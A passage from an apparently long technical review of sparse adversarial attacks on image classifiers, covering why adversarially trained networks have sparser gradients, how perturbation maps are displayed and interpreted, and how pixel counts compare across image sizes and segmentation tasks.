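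In other attacks, a longer search changes less of the input. *RLGPA* (2026) presents a sparse attack that uses only the model's final label. In examples on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the changes were widespread after 1,000 queries and confined to small areas after 20,000. If the search takes longer on a robust model, comparing it with a less robust model after the same number of queries could make the robust model's perturbation look less sparse.

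There is some evidence that a model's training can affect the structure of perturbations even when the attack and its budget stay the same. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) ran a 20-step l-infinity attack on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255 and compared the frequencies in the perturbations. High frequencies correspond to fine detail and low frequencies to broad, gradual changes. The perturbations for a ViT-B/16 with ordinary training had more of their strength in the middle frequencies than those for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16. However, this attack is dense, meaning it can change every pixel, so the result provides little evidence about how many pixels must change.

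A test of whether attackers must change more pixels to fool robust models should use attacks that change as few pixels as possible. The pixel-budget tests on CIFAR-10 described earlier come closest to this. They suggest that dense adversarial training makes an attacker change a few more pixels, but nowhere near the whole image.

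## Why do adversarially trained models have sparser gradients?

Networks trained against l-infinity attacks tend to have sparser input gradients than ordinary networks, meaning that fewer pixels have much influence on the output. But experiments suggest that an attacker must change more pixels to fool them, not fewer. On CIFAR-10, the minimum is typically a few pixels higher after l-infinity training, and Duhme and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks change almost the whole image.

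Part of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of training. Duhme and colleagues attacked three-quarters of the images in each training batch, choosing p at random between 1 and 2 for each attack, rather than using l-infinity attacks. As explained below, theory gives a reason to expect sparse gradients after l-infinity training but not after theirs. The difference in training does not explain the results for l-infinity networks on CIFAR-10, whose gradients are sparser even though an attacker must change more pixels.

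### From pictures to measurements

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences a network's answer. The simplest kind plots the size of the input gradient. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted input gradients in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* and found that those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

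Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how well the gradient lines up with the image. The median alignment rose with robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. But a gradient can resemble the image without being sparse. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, called the saliency maps of robust networks "much more sparse", but they judged this by eye, from maps that averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of each image.

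Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured sparsity with the Gini index. They compared l-infinity adversarial training with ordinary training with an l1 penalty on the model's weights. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index over a model trained with neither.

| Dataset | Model | Gain from l-infinity training | Gain from l1 penalty on weights |
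|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom (tabular data) | logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (tabular data) | logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |

These figures are for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the input and multiplies this average by the difference between the two images. A pixel that matches the reference scores zero, however large its gradient. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) also measured the raw gradient. Adversarial training raised its Gini index from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The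 gain on ImageNette may be small because the training budget was 1/255, compared with about 25/255 on the other two datasets.

### Why weak features lose their weight

The effect is easiest to explain in a model with one layer. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let w be the weights, so that the margin is y(w·x). An l-infinity attacker with limit ε moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε times the l1 norm of the weights. As Chalasani and colleagues show, adversarial training then minimises the average of

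g(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x))

where g is a loss that rises as the margin falls. The attack therefore acts like a penalty on the l1 norm of the weights.

This penalty removes weak features. A feature's strength here is the average of y times its value, after shifting the feature so that the two classes are centred on zero. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, on average, a training step shrinks the weight of any feature whose strength is below ε, provided that the feature is independent of the others within each class. With ε = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.05 loses weight, while one of strength 0.3 can still gain it. Ordinary training would use both. Tsipras and colleagues saw this pattern in a linear classifier that distinguished fives from sevens in MNIST. Robust training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a certain level, whereas ordinary training gave some weight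 even to weakly correlated pixels.

In a one-layer model, the gradient is proportional to the weights. This may be why the direct l1 penalty worked about as well as adversarial training on the tabular data. A deep network's gradient combines the weights of all its layers, so making the weights sparse doesn't necessarily make the gradient sparse. A theory that explains the results for convolutional networks has to link the attack to the gradient itself.

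### From an attack to a penalty on the gradient

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, by Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, develops such a theory for networks with two layers. It starts from a result in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021). With two classes, a classifier's error rate under attack is its ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that it labels correctly and that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Dividing this share by ε gives a kind of boundary length, in which the parts of the boundary where data are denser count more.

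A network outputs a continuous score f, and the corresponding quantity for a score is called a total variation. It is the average amount by which the worst change within the limit pushes the score in the wrong direction, divided by ε. Lunk and colleagues study networks that minimise

ordinary loss + ε × total variation + λ × weight decay

For a small ε, the score changes almost linearly within the limit, so the largest possible change depends only on the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, −1, 0.5) and the attacker may move each input by up to 0.01. The best attack moves all three inputs by the full amount, each in the direction that adds to the change. The score then changes by 0.01 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.045, which is 0.01 times the gradient's l1 norm. With an l2 limit of 0.01, the best attack follows the gradient's direction and changes the score by 0.01 times the gradient's l2 norm, or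 about 0.032. In general, the total variation approaches the average dual norm of the gradient as ε shrinks.

The choice of attack therefore determines which gradients training favours. The table compares two gradients with the same l2 norm.

| Attack used in training | Penalised norm | Penalty for gradient (1, 0) | Penalty for gradient (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | l1 | 1 | 1.414 |
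| l2 | l2 | 1 | 1 |
| l1 | l-infinity | 1 | 0.707 |

Only the l-infinity attack gives sparse gradients a smaller penalty. For an attack with p between 1 and 2, the penalised norm has an exponent of 2 or more, so the mixed training that Duhme and colleagues used should not favour sparse gradients and might favour more uniform ones.

An l1 penalty also keeps pushing small elements towards zero. Reducing one element from 0.01 to 0 always lowers the l1 norm by 0.01. If the other elements have an l2 norm of 1, the same reduction lowers the l2 norm by only about 0.00005, so an l2 penalty does little to remove the last traces of a weak feature.

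### What the theorem covers

The main theorem describes what happens as the numbers of training examples and neurons grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. One permitted choice is as many neurons as examples, n, with ε and λ both equal to n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million examples. Some subsequence of the best networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest achievable ordinary loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, the limit has the smallest value of

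average l1 norm of the gradient + α × complexity

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and a function's complexity is the smallest weight decay penalty among two-layer networks of any width that represent it. In effect, the attack breaks ties between classifiers that are equally good on unaltered data.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional data. In a central square, each label has a probability of 50%, so the boundary can run anywhere there without affecting the expected accuracy. Ordinary training produced a boundary that oscillated wildly in the square. Training against l-infinity attacks produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where only one of the two inputs affects the score. Training against l2 attacks also produced a short, simple boundary, but it ran roughly diagonally, so both inputs affected the score.

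The theorem applies to two-layer networks with two classes and a vanishing budget, whereas developers train deep networks at a fixed budget such as 8/255. It also requires weight decay to stay in proportion to ε, so that α is neither zero nor infinite. The theorem's objective is a variant of the usual adversarial training objective. The two match for some losses, such as the error rate, but not for cross-entropy, which most image classifiers use.

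A less rigorous argument applies to networks with any number of layers. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that, to a first approximation, training on both the original and the attacked images is the same as penalising the dual norm of the loss gradient, with a weight of ε/2. The approximation holds only while ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear.

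### Smaller gradients or more concentrated ones?

A penalty on the l1 norm can make a gradient more concentrated or just smaller, and some sparsity measures don't distinguish between the two. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several l-infinity budgets, with five random seeds per budget, and also examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. In both cases, adversarial training lowered the l1 norm of the gradient and raised the share of its elements below a fixed threshold, even at small budgets that hardly affected ordinary accuracy. But halving every element of a gradient would also lower its norm and raise that share, without making it any more concentrated.

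The Hoyer measure provides better evidence because it does not depend on the gradient's overall size. It rose with the l-infinity budget for both architectures. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay barely changed it. Training ResNet-18 against l2 attacks changed robust accuracy and the l1 norm, but the Hoyer measure stayed about the same and fell slightly at larger budgets. The dual-norm argument predicts these results, which suggest that the extra concentration comes from training against l-infinity attacks rather than from robustness in general.

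"Sparse" is relative here. A histogram of the ResNet-50 gradients shows that very few elements are exactly zero, though most are close to it. Lunk and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer measure was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective. For the 3,072 channel values in each image, these scores correspond to effective supports of roughly 2,390, 1,980 and 1,890. Drawing 3,072 random numbers from a normal distribution would give a score of about 0.21, so even the sparser of these gradients are spread over most of the image.

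Much of the robustness comes from reducing the gradient's size. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* trained a Swin Transformer on unaltered ImageNet images with a penalty on gradient size.

This 2024 paper reports that a network trained without attacked images reached a robust accuracy of 51.58% against l-infinity attacks with a limit of 4/255, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarial training. Training the network took 60% of the computation that adversarial training used.

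### A third linear model

The linear models from the first section show how a gradient can become sparser while the minimum count rises. Model A has weights (2, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and model B has six weights of 1. A new model, C, has weights (1, 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). All three start with a margin of 2.9, and each input may move by at most 1.

To defeat model C, an attacker first changes the two inputs with the largest weights, which lowers the margin by 2, to 0.9. Changing any of the other four lowers it by only 0.25. After five changes the margin is still 0.15, so the attacker has to change all six inputs.

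| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 norm of the gradient | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Hoyer measure of the gradient | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Smallest successful l-infinity change | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.967 |
| Minimum count | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Model C's gradient is exactly as concentrated as model A's, but half the size. If ordinary training produced model B and l-infinity training produced model C, the gradient would become sparser, and both the l-infinity robustness and the minimum count would double.

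Robustness depends on the gradient's size relative to the margin. Doubling all of model C's scores would give it the same weights as model A and a margin of 5.8, without changing any of its answers. A low l1 norm therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is robust, because the network may just produce smaller scores. Etmann and colleagues avoid this problem in their estimate of l2 robustness by dividing the gap between two class scores by the l2 norm of the difference between their gradients.

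For any linear model, the minimum count is the smallest k for which the k most damaging changes add up to at least the margin. Concentrating the gradient lowers this count if the gradient's l1 norm and the margin stay the same, as comparing A with B shows. Shrinking the gradient relative to the margin raises the count. L-infinity training can concentrate and shrink the gradient at the same time, so gradient sparsity alone isn't enough to predict whether the count will rise or fall.

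### Where the linear picture fails

Model C shows that sparser gradients and higher minimum counts can occur together, but not that they do in deep networks. Lunk and colleagues did not measure minimum counts, and Duhme and colleagues did not measure gradients. A direct test would measure the margin, the gradient and the minimum count on the same networks.

Curvature also limits the comparison, because it often makes gradients poor predictors of the effect of a full pixel change. A pixel that looks unimportant on a saliency map may therefore still matter a great deal to a sparse attack.

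The linear estimate works better for small, dense changes. Etmann and colleagues found that their linear estimate was fairly close to the l2 distances that attacks needed, even though the networks were not linear all the way to the decision boundary. A gradient can therefore be a reasonable guide to a network's l2 robustness but a poor guide to the minimum number of input features an attack must change.

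### Sparser maps are not always more stable

Curvature also makes the gradient itself change from one input to the next. For a one-layer model whose output is H(w·x), Bhusal and colleagues prove that

change in gradient ≤ (largest |H″|) × ‖w‖₂² × ‖x′ − x‖₂

where H″ is the second derivative of H, a measure of its curvature. Smaller weights and less curvature thus make for a steadier saliency map.

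In their experiments, when they added random noise that left the predicted class unchanged, the maps of adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure than those of ordinary networks. But for raw gradients, adversarial training worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's scores. This measure, for which lower values are better, rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette.

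The second result needs careful interpretation because adversarial training is meant to make the scores change less, and a smaller change in the scores makes this measure worse even if the map changes no more than before.

Bhusal and colleagues then added a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. This improved output stability on all three datasets, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, and changed the Gini index by at most 0.01. They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to choose the most comprehensible of three maps. Of these, 58% chose the map from the blurred network, 27% chose the one from ordinary adversarial training, and 15% chose the one from the undefended network. Some described the maps from ordinary adversarial training as "sharper but incomplete", so a sparser map can leave out parts of the object that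 people expect to see.

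## What can be read from a picture of the changed pixels?

A picture of a perturbation shows which pixels an attack changed, unlike a saliency map. Sparse perturbations look easy to interpret because a viewer can see a handful of dots on a photograph of a bird and ask why the attack changed those pixels. Several research groups claim that the dots mark features the network uses, but most of their evidence consists of selected images, and the few quantitative tests give the claim only limited support.

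### The main displays

A signed perturbation map shows the attacked image minus the original. Mid-grey means no change, lighter means an increase and darker a decrease, with each colour channel treated separately. If channel values run from 0 to 1, the displayed value is

0.5 + a × change

where a is an amplification factor. A factor of 0.5 fits every possible change into the valid range, which suits sparse perturbations. With the same factor, a dense perturbation limited to 8/255 would look like a plain grey square, so researchers amplify it. A factor of 16 turns it into strong black-and-white noise.

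A mask is a simpler picture that marks every changed pixel in white and leaves the rest black, so it shows where the changes are but not how large they are. For a dense perturbation, the mask is almost entirely white unless small changes are left out, and those can matter. In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) kept only the largest changes made by Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, as many as their own sparse attack made, and 6.7% of the attacked images still fooled the network. A fairer test would have let the l2 attack readjust the remaining changes, as their own method can.

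Adding up the masks for many images gives a map of how often an attack changes each position. The map can show that the attack generally tends to change certain positions, such as those near the centre, but it combines images whose objects lie in different places. The counts also need to be compared with what chance would produce. If an attack changed 20 of 1,024 pixels at random in each of 1,000 images, each position would be changed about 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Two or three positions would probably be changed more than 32 times by chance.

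An overlay places the perturbation on top of a saliency map or a class-activation map. A class-activation map combines the feature maps of a late layer (grids of the layer's responses) into one picture of the regions that support a given class. Grad-CAM, a common version, weights each feature map by the gradient of the class score. The overlay can show whether an attack changed those regions, but a class-activation map is coarse. With 14 by 14 cells on a 224-by-224 image, each cell covers 256 pixels, so the overlay cannot show why the attack changed one pixel rather than its neighbour.

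### Following one pixel through the layers

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su introduced propagation maps, which show how changing one pixel alters each layer of a network. They run the network on the original and the attacked image and subtract the feature maps. The value at each position in layer i is

PMᵢ = maxₖ (Fᵢₖ − F′ᵢₖ)

where Fᵢₖ and F′ᵢₖ are the layer's k-th feature map for the original and the attacked image. A second version averages over k instead of taking the maximum. The paper's abstract speaks of absolute differences, but the formula keeps the sign. As written, the maximum would hide positions where every response rose, and the average would let rises and falls cancel.

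In one successful attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, a change that began as a small spot strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Some spreading is inevitable in a convolutional network, because each output of a 3×3 convolution depends on a neighbourhood of inputs. Without downsampling, one pixel can influence an area of 3×3 after one layer, 5×5 after two and 33×33 after 16, which is larger than a CIFAR-10 image.

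The influence of a failed attack can spread as far as that of a successful one. In one failed attack, the influence had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, it was at least as strong as in the successful example, and the network's confidence in the correct answer fell from 99% to 52%. A third produced a similar map, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks also looked alike, except that the failed changes tended to lie farther from the centre and spread more evenly. A propagation map therefore shows where the network's responses changed, but not whether those changes affected the answer.

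Vargas and Su also tested how much the position matters. For each successful attack, they applied the same colour change to a random pixel and, separately, to an adjacent one. Changing the random pixel worked in 3.1% of cases on ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet, an older convolutional network, while changing the adjacent pixel worked in 31.3% and 33.1%. They conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of the image that individual responses depend on, and that nearby pixels are equally vulnerable. "Equally" seems too strong, because the description of the experiment implies that these percentages are shares of the successful attacks, so moving the change by one pixel undid about two-thirds of them.

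### Faces, wings and antlers

Modas and colleagues found that SparseFool, their attack based on a local linear model, changed pixels around the eyes, ears, nose or mouth in many CIFAR-10 pictures of animals. Some changes instead resembled features of the wrong class. When the network classified a bird as a plane, they seemed to form parts such as wings or a tail, and when it labelled a picture "deer", they lay around the head like antlers.

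The pattern was weaker on ImageNet. Changes to animal pictures often gathered around the head, but they did not consistently fall on particular features, and in many images they spread to other parts. Modas and colleagues compared three networks and found the changes in the same general areas but arranged differently. They judged all this by eye, and Modas (2022) calls the link between changed pixels and image features "qualitative" in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*.

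Two of their measurements allow a rough check. In one, they set randomly chosen channel values to 0 or 255, changing as many values in each channel as SparseFool did at the median. In the other, they tested whether perturbations made for one network fooled another. When SparseFool attacked a network directly, it fooled that network on 100% of the images.

| Network tested | Random changes | Perturbations made for another network |
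|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.2% | 25.3% (ResNet-101), 28.2% (DenseNet-161) |
| ResNet-101 | 13.2% | 10.8% (VGG-16), 17.5% (DenseNet-161) |
| DenseNet-161 | 14.5% | 8.2% (VGG-16), 12.1% (ResNet-101) |

The random changes did far worse than a direct attack, so SparseFool's choice of positions and colours matters for the network it attacks. But on other networks, its perturbations did only somewhat better than random changes, and on DenseNet-161 they did worse. The comparison is imperfect, because the random changes always went to extreme values and could fall on different pixels in each channel. Still, perturbations that marked features common to all three networks should have had a clearer advantage. Modas and colleagues conclude that the networks share some information but that the perturbations mostly depend on the network.

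### Obscuring and leading noise

*Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) divides the changes in a sparse perturbation into two kinds. "Obscuring noise" covers features of the correct class so that the network no longer recognises it, and "leading noise" adds features of the wrong class.

Their attack starts from a dense perturbation of up to 4/255 per channel value and learns a weight for each value. The loss favours the wrong answer and penalises the number of positive weights. The attack then restores the original values where the weights are below a threshold and enlarges the remaining changes. It changed an average of 44 values on CIFAR-10 and 57 on ImageNet to produce any wrong answer, and 69 and 136 to produce the least likely class. The paper calls these values pixels, but its percentages match a count of channel values.

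The enlargement step can change a channel value x by at most the smaller of x and 1 − x, so a mid-grey value can change by up to 0.5 but a black or white one cannot change. A picture from this attack will therefore show little change in very dark or very bright areas, even if the network relies on them.

Lin and colleagues interpreted the perturbations by comparing maps from Grad-CAM and its finer-grained version, Guided Grad-CAM, before and after the attack. On a photograph of a candle, the maps for VGG-16 highlighted the wick. After the attack, the network classified the image as toilet tissue. The researchers drew one box around the changes over the wick, which they called obscuring noise, and another around changes within the shape of toilet tissue, which they called leading noise. They described the same two kinds of noise in a second example, where ResNet-50 classified a canoe as a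 wing.

Two images can illustrate the distinction, but they are too few to show how often it holds. Lin and colleagues also did not remove the changes in either box to see what effect those changes had. The invented scores below show what one would look for in such a test.

| Changes kept | Score for "candle" | Score for "toilet tissue" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | candle |
| Over the wick | 8 | 7 | candle |
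| In the tissue shape | 10 | 9 | candle |
| Both | 8 | 9 | toilet tissue |

The names fit here because the first group lowers the score for "candle" and the second raises the score for "toilet tissue". If the changes over the wick had raised the "toilet tissue" score instead, they would be leading noise even though they cover the wick. Removing either group restores the correct answer, so the test has to record both scores to tell the two roles apart.

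In 2018, Xu and colleagues studied photographs that contained objects of both the correct and the wrong class. They found that perturbations suppressed the region most important to the correct label and promoted the region that supported the wrong one. Lin and colleagues later explained perturbations by the same two effects, believing that they were the first to do so.

### Attacks that change whole regions

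Scattered pixel changes are hard to interpret, so some attacks are designed to concentrate changes in groups of neighbouring pixels. StrAttack, by Xu and colleagues, divides the image into groups and adds the l2 norm of each group's change to the quantity it minimises. At each step, this penalty reduces every group's norm by a fixed amount, or to zero if the norm is already smaller than that amount. If the amount is 0.2, a norm of 0.5 falls to 0.3, and a norm of 0.1 falls to zero, which removes the change to that group.

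On CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed 487 of the 3,072 channel values in the average case, while Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack changed 2,956. The two attacks' perturbations had almost the same l2 norm. On ImageNet, StrAttack changed 52,328 values, about a fifth as many as the l2 attack but still too many to inspect one by one. When the network classified an altered picture of an ostrich as a unicycle, the changed region matched a unicycle's frame.

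Xu and colleagues also defined an interpretability score, which measures how much of a perturbation falls in a highlighted region:

interpretability score = ‖B ∘ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

Here B is 1 where a saliency map exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies element by element. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies where B is 1. With class-activation maps instead of saliency maps, the average score over 500 ImageNet examples was 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for the l2 attack.

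These scores are less impressive than they look because they rise with the size of the region. A perturbation of equal strength everywhere scores √f if the region covers a share f of the image, which gives 0.32 for 10% of the image and 0.84 for 70%. Comparing two attacks' scores for the same region is therefore more informative than either score alone. The measure is also partly circular with saliency maps, since the map and the attack both use derivatives of the same network. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that StrAttack's advantage seems small on the saliency-map version, though StrAttack changes far fewer pixels.

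Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, present ATOS, which uses a smooth count of changed groups:

smooth group count = Σ (1 − exp(−‖δ_g‖₂² / 2σ²))

The sum is over the groups, and δ_g is the part of the perturbation in group g. As σ shrinks, the sum approaches the number of groups that contain any change. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) uses this number as its group count.

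The groups in ATOS are overlapping windows, which on CIFAR-10 are four by four pixels and spaced one pixel apart. A changed pixel away from the image's edge belongs to 16 windows, so 16 changed pixels can affect 256 windows if they are far apart, but only 49 if they form a four-by-four block. The penalty therefore favours compact regions, whatever the network responds to. Heshmati and colleagues describe the regions as critical from the network's perspective, but compactness is not evidence for this, and only the regions' location and content can support it.

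GSE, an earlier attack by Sadiku and colleagues, also produces group-sparse perturbations meant to explain a network's decisions. It combines a non-convex penalty with accelerated gradient descent. Heshmati and colleagues report that earlier group attacks, including StrAttack and GSE, either succeed too rarely or do not always produce structured perturbations.

### Sparse counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to differ for the model's output to change. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) calls a counterfactual valid if it changes the classification, sparse if it changes few features, and proximal if it stays similar to the original input. A sparse counterfactual may not be proximal, because the few changes can be very large.

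Every successful sparse perturbation is a valid counterfactual, but it may explain nothing to a person. In *Clarity* (2022), a method designed to make sparse changes altered an image of a 5 so that the network classified it as a 1, but the altered image still contained noise. *Clarity* notes that adversarial training greatly improves such images.

Boreiko and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe attack described earlier to generate visual counterfactuals under an l1.5 limit, which reduces weak changes, such as those in the background, more than an l2 limit does. It also doesn't restrict the step to a few isolated pixels, as an l1 limit would. Most pixels can still change slightly, so the changes are concentrated but not sparse by the l0 count.

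Counterfactuals also depend on the kind of features a model has learned. Heshmati and colleagues distinguish robust features, which resemble natural parts of an image, from non-robust ones, which look like noise but help a network predict the label. Ordinary networks use both, but adversarial training puts more weight on robust features, so an attack on an adversarially trained network more often has to make a change that people can recognise. Heshmati and colleagues say that ATOS can replace important regions of the original class with robust features of the target class.

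### Features or artefacts of the search?

A changed pixel thus has at least three possible explanations. It may belong to a feature that both people and the network use, such as an antler. It may affect a feature that the network uses but people cannot recognise. Or the search may have selected it when many other pixels would have worked equally well. Telling these cases apart requires further experiments, because a picture alone does not show which one applies.

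One check is to repeat the attack with another random seed or another method and count the pixels that both perturbations change. Two random sets of 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image share 0.39 pixels on average. If both attacks choose pixels at random within an object that covers a quarter of the image, the average rises to about 1.6. An overlap above this suggests that the particular pixels matter. Lin and colleagues averaged their comparative results over five trials but did not report whether the trials changed the same pixels. Zhong and colleagues found hardly any overlap between a one-step attack and sparse-AutoAttack, but the one-step attack was failing.

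Deletion, which restores a pixel's original colour, tests whether the changed pixels have the effect that an interpretation attributes to them. If the network then classifies the image correctly again, this shows only that the pixel was necessary for the attack, which is true by definition of every pixel in a perturbation with the fewest possible changed pixels. The change in each class score is more informative, as in the candle example.

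Copying a pattern into another picture tests whether it has the same effect there. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) selects regions in two photographs such that copying a region from the second into the first moves the network's prediction towards the second photograph's class. A similar test could copy SparseFool's antler-like changes onto other pictures of birds. If the network responds to them as it does to antlers, they should raise the "deer" score more than placing the same colours at random around the head does.

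Random controls should match the number and size of the changes, and also account for how much of the picture the object fills. If a bird fills 40% of a photograph, about 40% of randomly chosen pixels will land on it. Lin and colleagues' observation that their attack tends to change the bird in photographs of birds therefore doesn't show by itself that the attack changes the bird more than chance would.

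Transfer to other models can show that a perturbation exploits something the models share. Lin and colleagues report that their perturbations for VGG-19 also fooled the closely related VGG-16 on 99.1% of images and the less similar ResNet-152 on 55.1%. These rates are much higher than SparseFool's, but most other attacks in the experiment also transferred well, so high transfer does not single out these perturbations as meaningful. Sparse-RS, for example, reached 85.2% on VGG-16. Poor transfer does not show that a perturbation is meaningless either, because two networks can rely on different features.

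### How a display can mislead

Scaling can make very different perturbations look alike. If each map is scaled so that its largest change appears at full brightness, a perturbation that never exceeds 4/255 looks as strong as one that turns pixels from black to white. Vargas and Su scale most of their propagation maps separately for each layer, using the original feature map's maximum, so equally bright spots in two layers can represent changes of very different sizes. A caption should include the amplification factor and whether all panels share the same scale.

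Shrinking an image can also hide isolated changed pixels. Reducing it to a quarter of its width can average each block of four by four pixels, which leaves a single changed pixel with a sixteenth of its contrast. Readers may then think the attack is invisible when it is obvious at full size. Enlarging the dots to make them visible exaggerates how much of the image the attack changed.

Hand-picked examples are harder to correct for. If the changes resembled the wrong class in only 2% of 4,000 images, researchers would still have 80 images to choose a convincing figure from. Choosing the images at random before looking at the perturbations avoids this.

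Tests with people can also replace the researchers' own judgement. Goyal and colleagues found that people learning to distinguish bird species did better when they saw counterfactual explanations as well as training examples. This shows that the explanations were useful for teaching, but not that they described the network correctly. For leading noise, researchers could show people only the perturbation map and ask which of ten classes the network chose. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so a much higher rate on randomly chosen images would show that the resemblance is more than the researchers' impression.

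## Does the count mean the same for other tasks and other kinds of input?

Most of the counts so far are of changed pixels in images that a classifier assigns a single label. Comparing them with counts from another setting requires fixing the unit of change, the size of the input, the values a changed unit may take, and the definition of failure.

Even among image classifiers, the input size alone makes a large difference.

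| Image size | Pixels | 20 pixels as a share | Pixels in 1% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 2.0% | 10 |
| 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 0.04% | 502 |
| 384 by 384 | 147,456 | 0.014% | 1,475 |
| 2,048 by 1,024 | 2,097,152 | 0.001% | 20,972 |

Reporting the share of pixels changed instead of the count doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a 32-by-32 image is enlarged to 224 by 224 by turning each pixel into a block of 49 identical pixels. An attack that changed 20 pixels in the original must now change 980 to produce the same picture, so here the share is the better measure. But a real photograph of that size contains more detail, and a single pixel in it can matter more than one pixel in a block of 49.

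In the tests described earlier, changing about ten pixels made an ordinary CIFAR-10 network wrong on almost every image, while an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 required about 50. The ImageNet network looks more robust by this count but more fragile when the count is taken as a share of the input, because 50 pixels are only 0.1% of an ImageNet input, equivalent to a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

### Segmentation: one image, many outputs

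A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. An attack can therefore change only some of the labels, so the minimum number of pixels it must alter has no obvious definition. Altering one pixel may flip one output label, which hardly matters, while flipping all of them may be impossible. To reuse minimum-count attacks from image classification, Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, had to choose what share of the output labels must change. A different threshold would give a different count for the same network and image.

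They measured the damage by mean intersection over union (MIoU), which is the average of a score computed for each class. The score is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that it assigns to the class, truly belong to the class, or both. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as car, 50 of them correctly, the score for that class is 50/150, or 0.33.

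The SegPAR attack uses only the network's output labels and is allowed up to 1,000 queries per image. Its target is to change about 5% of the pixels in each region that the network assigns to one class. The table gives results on 100 images each from Cityscapes (street scenes) and VOC2012 (everyday objects). DDCAT is a form of adversarial training, and SegFormer and SETR are transformers.

| Dataset | Network | Pixels changed | MIoU before | MIoU after |
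|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3, ordinary training | 3.33% | 0.798 | 0.101 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3, DDCAT | 4.24% | 0.710 | 0.428 |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer, ordinary training | 3.96% | 0.802 | 0.341 |
| Cityscapes | SETR, ordinary training | 3.89% | 0.780 | 0.481 |
| VOC2012 | DeepLabV3, ordinary training | 2.24% | 0.861 | 0.238 |
| VOC2012 | DeepLabV3, DDCAT | 2.73% | 0.828 | 0.297 |

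The 5% target largely determines the share of changed pixels, so the scores after the attack are more informative about the networks than the shares are. The shares also amount to many pixels, since 3.33% of an image at the full Cityscapes resolution of 2,048 by 1,024 is about 70,000 pixels.

Under attack, DeepLabV3 keeps 60% of its MIoU on Cityscapes after adversarial training and 13% after ordinary training. On VOC2012, the figures are 36% and 28%. Song and colleagues suspect that image resolution explains part of this difference, because a larger image gives the attack more places to search with the same 1,000 queries. If so, some of the apparent robustness on Cityscapes comes from an incomplete search. An incomplete search can't explain all of it, because the same attack left the ordinarily trained network with only 13% of its MIoU on the same images.

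The scores are upper limits in any case. SegPAR came close to Sparse-PGD but did not match it.

### An X on a photograph

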